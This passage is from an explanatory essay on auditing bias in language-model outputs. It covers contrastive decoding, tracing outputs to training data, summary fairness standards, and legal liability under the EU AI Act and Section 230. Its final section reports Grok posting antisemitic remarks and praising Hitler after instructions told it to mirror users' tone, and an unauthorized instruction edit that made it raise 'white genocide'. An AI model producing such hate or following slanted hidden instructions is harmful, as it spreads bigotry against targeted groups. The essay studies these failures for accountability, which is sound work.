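With λ = 0, the model writes as usual. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the inputs.

In one example of applying this method to bias, Flan-T5, a small model from Google, had to explain why an aspiring doctor had failed an interview. It normally wrote "too nervous" for both a woman and a man. With λ = 50, it wrote that the woman "wore the wrong outfit to her interview" and that the man lacked the required skills and experience. An audit of ordinary outputs would have missed this difference.

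Another test asked why software developers with different names had failed a job interview. Raters counted a reason as biased if it concerned something like the person's origin, religion or appearance. For Egyptian men's names, the share of biased reasons from Flan-T5 rose from 10% with ordinary decoding to 45% with λ = 10. For American men's names, it stayed at zero.

Comparing two inputs hides any bias the model shows under both, just as an identity swap does. For example, with ordinary decoding, all of GPT-2's reasons were biased for both groups, such as "was too fat" for American names and "was a Muslim" for Egyptian ones. With λ = 50, the biased reasons for American names disappeared.

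The exaggerated outputs also don't show how often real users would see the bias, since a large λ can magnify a trivial difference. Yona and colleagues suggest measuring the smallest λ that makes the two outputs clearly different. A small value means changing the input had a strong effect.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

If a biased word didn't come from the input, an auditor may want to find the training examples that led the model to produce it. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Repeating this for every example in a large training set would take far too much computation.

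Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z:

influence of z on y ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(y) is the gradient of the output's log-probability, the direction to change the model's weights to make y more likely. g(z) is the same gradient for the training example z. H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. The influence is large and positive if learning z made y more likely. H is very large for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

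*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations by retraining small models on controlled selections of data. Highly influential examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact being traced. An auditor tracing a biased output could therefore find training examples that contain no visible bias. The tests did not cover bias, and the largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

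In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested methods for tracing toxic and biased behaviour. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and checked whether each method could find them. No method was best on every task in the benchmark, and ordinary text classifiers sometimes did as well or better. Performance fell substantially when the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style but train the model to do the opposite. Deleting everything a method flagged could therefore remove these refusals and make the model less safe.

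Testing a whole category of training data is easier than testing a single example. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained new translation models for eight languages, with and without the sentence pairs in which one side had more toxic words than the other. Removing those pairs cut the total number of flagged translations from 17,080 to 1,853, with little loss of quality in most languages. This is good evidence that mismatched training pairs cause much of the added toxicity in such models, though it can't show which pair was responsible for a particular word.

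### When the output depends on a neutral source

The main objection to using these methods in a bias audit is that an output can depend on the source even when the source isn't biased. For example, the Kurdish word for "claw" strongly influenced the English translation, but the Kurdish word wasn't offensive.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) found a similar effect with gender stereotypes. Nine models received a sentence that mentioned a concept associated with women, then gave the likely gender of a person in the scene. They answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% after a control sentence, although the person was unrelated to the concept. A removal method would correctly identify the concept as a cause of the extra "female" answers. But the sentence did not indicate the person's gender, so the stereotype came from the model.

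Deleting a whole sentence can also combine the effects of a fact and a judgement. Suppose these are the chances that a summary calls a patient difficult:

| What the notes say | Chance of "difficult" in the summary |
|---|---|
| "The difficult patient refused two scans" | 60% |
| "The patient refused two scans" | 25% |
| Nothing about the scans | 2% |

Deleting the nurse's whole sentence lowers the chance by 58 percentage points, while deleting only the word "difficult" lowers it by 35. The other 23 points come from how the model responds to a neutral statement that the patient refused two scans, so deleting the whole sentence can make the nurse's wording seem almost entirely to blame when it is only partly so. An auditor should therefore change only the judgement, as when planting bias.

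The auditor also has to label the source, as in paired labelling. Combining that label with the tracing result gives four possibilities:

| | The source contains the bias | The source is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **The output depends on the source** | The model probably repeated the bias | The model misread or stereotyped the source |
| **The output hardly depends on the source** | The model would probably have written it anyway | The model probably invented it |

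If the source is neutral, the model added the bias, whatever the tracing score. A developer can still use the score to choose a remedy. Costa-jussà and colleagues recommend cleaning the training data to prevent mistranslations, and reducing hallucination to prevent invented toxic words. When the source is biased but the output hardly depends on it, correcting the source would probably not help.

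## Who should answer for a biased output

What caused a biased output, who could have prevented it, and who should take the blame or pay for the harm are separate questions. Suppose an audit shows that a summary took the word "difficult" from a nurse's notes. The nurse's wording is a cause of the biased summary, but that doesn't mean the nurse should answer for it. The nurse may have written the note years ago for two colleagues, with no idea that software would later condense it for every doctor who saw the patient.

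Audits mostly address the cause of a biased output. They can estimate how much the nurse's wording and the model each contributed, although the two contributions may not add up to the whole effect.

Each party's ability to prevent a biased summary depends on what it controls and knows. The provider, which makes the model available, can change the training, the sampling rule and the default instructions, but may never see the hospital's notes. The hospital, as the deployer, can correct its notes, choose which ones to supply and instruct the model to attribute each opinion to its source. The doctor could open the original note, although the summary is meant to make that unnecessary. Any of them might have prevented the same biased summary, so showing that the hospital could have does not clear the provider of responsibility.

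The party at fault and the party that pays can also be different. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes even when the managers did nothing wrong. A hospital might likewise compensate a patient for a summary that its staff could not realistically have checked. When people say that a company is responsible for an output, they may mean that it caused the bias, that it was careless, or that it should pay. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

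### Faithful summaries and corrected ones

Before blaming anyone, we need to know whether the output is faulty. Steen and Markert describe their standard, faithfulness without amplification, as equality of opportunity. Under this standard, two people who are equally prominent in an article should be equally likely to appear in the summary, whatever group they belong to. HELM's equal-shares score instead reflects equality of outcome.

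The same summary can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose an article quotes eight men and two women, all equally relevant. These are the scores for two possible summaries, using the same distance measure as HELM, where zero is best:

| People quoted in the summary | Distance from the article's mix | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Four men and one woman | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two men and two women | 0.30 | 0 |

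Better measurement can't settle which summary is fairer, because both sets of scores are correct.

The disagreement also affects how to read real results. Steen and Markert repeated their name-swapping experiment with names associated with Black and white Americans. Six of the seven models showed little or no difference in whom they mentioned. In the seventh, a BART model trained on BBC articles, people with Black-associated names had about 17% higher odds of being mentioned. This is a fault if summaries should be faithful to their source, but a small improvement if the news under-represents Black people and summaries should make up for it.

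Faithfulness matters most when the reader needs to know what the source contained. If a minister insults immigrants in a speech, a summary that says the minister "expressed concern about immigration" misreports the speech and shields the minister from criticism. A historian studying how colonial officials described the people they ruled needs the officials' own language, not a modernised version. A patient who complains about how staff wrote about them needs a summary of the record that shows the wording. Faithfulness is also easier to check than correction, since the auditor can compare the summary with the source. A developer who wants the model to correct sources has to decide what a fair version would look like for millions of documents that nobody at the company will read.

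The case for correcting bias in the source is stronger when people use the output in place of the source. A doctor taking over a patient's care wants to know about the patient rather than the nurse's opinion, and the experiments with stigmatizing notes showed that one stigmatizing sentence can shift a model's treatment decisions. Similarly, if most of the surviving letters from a region are by landowners, a school text that gives landowners the same share of attention describes the region badly, even though it reflects the archive accurately. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so it can often give more space to neglected people without stating anything false.

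A model can't represent women and men equally in a summary if the source mentions no women, unless it invents them. A rule requiring equal representation also doesn't cover an insult in one patient's notes, so a developer who wants to correct insults needs another rule about which language to remove.

The two standards conflict much less over bias that the model adds. Most of the clear gender bias that Steen and Markert found was in hallucinations, and they suggest reducing it by making summarisers more faithful.

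Attributing a judgement to its author often partly satisfies both sides. "A nurse described the patient as difficult after he refused two scans" preserves the record without presenting the nurse's opinion as a medical finding. But it is longer, and the next doctor still reads the word "difficult". For a handover note, it may be better to report only the refusals and link to the original. The right choice depends on what the summary is for, which the hospital knows and the provider of a general-purpose model usually doesn't. That is a good reason to let the deployer choose the standard, provided that the model follows it and the provider explains the model's default.

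### Blaming the input, the model or both

A developer who can always blame the input has little reason to make a model handle abusive text sensibly. Suppose an article reports that a neighbour called a man a thug, and the model's summary says that the man is a thug. The word came from the article, but the model turned a reported insult into a statement of fact. The developer could have foreseen the problem, because any model that summarises web pages will be given some abusive ones.

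Always blaming the model creates the opposite problem, because a hospital that can pass every complaint to its software supplier has no reason to examine its notes, which doctors also read directly. The supplier's easiest way to avoid complaints may be to remove anything that could offend, without telling the reader. The hospital's records then look better than they are. This softening can also be uneven, as with the browsers that toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them.

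Splitting the blame seems fairer but can leave nobody with enough reason to act. Suppose a fault causes $900 of harm, and any one of three parties could prevent it for $400. If each has to pay a third of the harm, each expects to lose $300, so none will spend the $400. A party that had to pay the full $900 would spend it.

One solution is to give each party a duty over what it controls, instead of a percentage of the blame. Another is to let the injured person claim the full amount from any party at fault, and let the parties divide the cost among themselves. This protects the injured person, but a small clinic might have to pay for a large developer's mistake.

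Suppose a nurse's notes call a patient difficult, and the model's summary repeats the word. If the hospital asked for a faithful account of the record, the complaint should be about the notes. If it asked for a handover summary without staff opinions, the model failed to follow the instruction, and its provider bears some responsibility. If the hospital gave no instruction, both it and the provider might have done better. In all three cases, before concluding that the bias came only from the notes, an auditor should remove the word and rerun them to see whether the model still describes the patient that way.

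Suppose the notes say only that the patient refused two scans, but the summary calls the patient difficult. The bias was added after the nurse wrote the notes, so the nurse did nothing wrong, and the model's provider is the first party to examine. But the hospital may also be responsible if it asked for "frank" assessments or kept using the model after staff reported the problem. A clinician may also have added the word while editing, as happened with some stigmatizing terms in the California clinics, so the hospital needs to keep both the model's draft and the signed note.

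A neutral input can trigger a biased output. The summariser that called Melissa Levin her company's first female executive made the error only when the article used a woman's name. Nobody was at fault for writing the name, and nobody would ask newspapers to stop naming women, so it makes no sense to blame the input. The provider could have tested for such errors before release by swapping identities in the input, and it can retrain the model, which most deployers can't. No provider can find every rare error in advance, so it is reasonable to ask how well it tested and what it did once people reported the fault.

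### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems separate duties over data. These systems include tools that filter job applications and AI safety components in some regulated products. A browser's news summaries would not normally qualify. A tool that only summarises applications for a human recruiter might not qualify either, because the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but the provider would still have to document why the tool is exempt.

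Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article addresses one source of generation-driven bias, the training data. It doesn't directly address bias from the sampling rule, although the Act's wider duty to manage risks might.

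Article 26(4), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. This duty extends only as far as the deployer's control. A hospital controls its own notes, but a company whose system searches the open web may have little control over the pages it retrieves. Those pages aren't training data either, so bias in them could fall outside both articles.

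Representative data can also be biased. If a hospital's staff describe some groups of patients as difficult more often than others, a representative set of their notes will contain that pattern. A regulator might answer that such remarks are not relevant to the system's purpose, but the wording is open to dispute. The wording is also hard to apply to instructions, since it isn't clear what a representative instruction would be.

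Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An auditor could use these logs to compare inputs with outputs, but only if the logs record both.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

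The amendment also added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. An auditor who can adequately test for bias by changing the patient's identity in invented notes may therefore have no right to use real patients' ethnicity. Under the article, this permission does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

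These rules tell organisations how to build and use a system. They don't settle who should compensate a person harmed by a particular output.

### The US test of "material contribution"

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from lawsuits over information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a service that is itself an "information content provider", meaning anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. According to *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026), courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ask whether a service "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". An auditor asks a similar question when checking whether harmful content came from the input or from the system.

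A federal court in California applied this test to generated text on March 24, 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks, which scammers advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images from an advertiser's message. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the false claims without "inspiration from the scammers", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". The fraudulent input was therefore not enough to give Meta Section 230 protection.

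The same judge dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms helped spread the ads, but not that its tools had written them. The judge treated the algorithms as neutral tools and held that Section 230 protected Meta.

Neither case settled who should pay. In *Bouck*, the court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and made no finding about what Meta's tool had written. In June, the judge dismissed the case because a federal securities law barred the claims. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the argument that got the plaintiffs past Section 230 also brought their suit under the securities law. If Meta helped write the ads, the suit was about false statements by Meta that led people to buy shares. Another judge applied the same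 reasoning to two similar cases in July.

Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies word for word, but not new text it generates. That reading is close to the distinction between carried-over and added bias, but it doesn't fit summaries well, because nearly all the wording of a summary may be new even when every claim comes from the source. If new wording is enough to lose protection, a company could be sued over a faithful paraphrase of somebody else's libel. If the model has to contribute to what makes the text illegal, the company might keep its protection for the paraphrase but lose it when the model states an allegation as fact. The material contribution test seems to favour the second interpretation.

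Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling went. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call it unprecedented to treat text generated with an advertiser's input as Meta's own creation. They argue that Meta's alleged contribution to the ads would have been enough for the judge to deny protection. The difference matters because helping someone commit a wrong and committing it oneself are different legal claims.

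Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, points out that the same court has reached different results for different uses of AI. In a 2024 case, it held that a platform did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate content. The firm concludes that the court has set no fixed rule.

AI companies might also argue that a chatbot only "remixes" what other people wrote in its training data. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says this defence should fail if the plaintiff can prove that a false claim existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. That would be difficult to prove about a huge training set, but it is much easier to show that a claim does not appear in the one document a model was asked to summarise.

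Courts also have to decide what a company knew. Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance of ads that looked fraudulent at a glance. Goldman criticises this as a superficial answer to the question of when a machine "knows" something. The same question would arise if a hospital used an automatic filter to check its summaries for bias and the filter missed an obvious case.

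Even if a company loses the protection of Section 230, the plaintiff still has to show that the output was unlawful, for example because it was fraudulent or defamatory. A summary that slants a news article or calls a patient difficult can be unfair without breaking any law.

### The dispute over Grok

On July 8, 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, which also owned X, attributed the posts to the chatbot's input rather than the model.

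xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a code update that was "independent of the underlying language model", according to a company statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update ran for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the three instructions that xAI blamed. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a conversation.

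Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, made the same case in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that it involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

Instructions and users' posts are both input, but not all of the bias necessarily came from them. When Grok answered an antisemitic post in the same tone, it carried over or amplified bias already in the post. But an instruction to be blunt and engaging contains no antisemitism, so if Grok followed it by making antisemitic remarks in a neutral conversation, the instruction only triggered the bias and the model added it.

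One exchange shows how hard it is to separate bias in the input from bias added by the model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a conversation about an account with a Jewish surname that had insulted children killed in the Texas floods. A user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok answered Hitler. The question mentioned neither Hitler nor Jews, but it may have been a deliberate provocation, and other posts in the conversation may have been antisemitic.

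Some critics thought the model itself was at fault. Members of the House of Representatives noted in a letter that Grok readily produced Nazi ideology when certain filters were removed, and asked why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in its training data and weights (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, 2025). Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, which can be full of conspiracy theories. But Mahadevan also said that a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, which supports part of xAI's account.

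Lim's point that the model had not changed doesn't answer the critics, because the model may already have had a tendency to produce such posts, which the earlier instructions kept in check. xAI's ablations are evidence that the three instructions mattered, but they can't show that the model contributed nothing. To test that, somebody would have to give the same instructions and conversations to other companies' models. If those models rarely praised Hitler, Grok's training would probably be part of the explanation.

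The House members also quoted Grok posts that attributed its behaviour to "Elon's recent tweaks", meaning changes by xAI's owner, Elon Musk. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's output is not a reliable source on changes to its own code, and Grok may have been repeating what users were saying.

Outsiders had trouble checking xAI's account. Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people was not in the instruction history that xAI had published. The line may have been in old code elsewhere in the system, which would fit xAI's explanation. If so, the published instructions did not include everything Grok received, and an auditor who relied on them would have blamed the model for the effects of a hidden instruction.

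Other critics were more concerned with xAI's testing and review before release than with which component had failed. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), legislators from both parties blamed gaps in that process. They noted that xAI had attributed earlier antisemitic comments to "unauthorized" modifications, and asked whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

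This criticism holds whether the instructions or the model caused Grok's posts. xAI trained the model, wrote the instructions, ran the chatbot and owned the network that supplied the users' posts. Users who wrote hate speech are to blame for it, but xAI chose to feed their posts to Grok and told it to match their tone. Blaming the input therefore changed what xAI had to fix, but xAI was still responsible.

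The cause mattered more to other organisations that used the model. Days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million to use Grok. The department's version should have been unaffected if the fault lay only in the connection to X, as Lim maintained, but it could have had the same problem with different instructions if the fault lay partly in the model.

In May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. If that is right, the bias came from the input even though the users' questions were neutral, because the instructions contained the slant. xAI was still responsible for deciding who could edit the instructions and who had to approve the changes.

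After the July posts, xAI removed the old code and said it had added more tests before release. The Decoder reported that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect statements if empirical evidence supported them, but told Grok not to engage directly with users trying to provoke or manipulate it.

The newer Grok 4 then repeated the name "MechaHitler" for a different reason. According to xAI, as reported in MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, users asked the model for its surname, and because it had none, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok's earlier posts. The question was neutral and the bias came from the retrieved pages, but those pages existed only because of the earlier posts.
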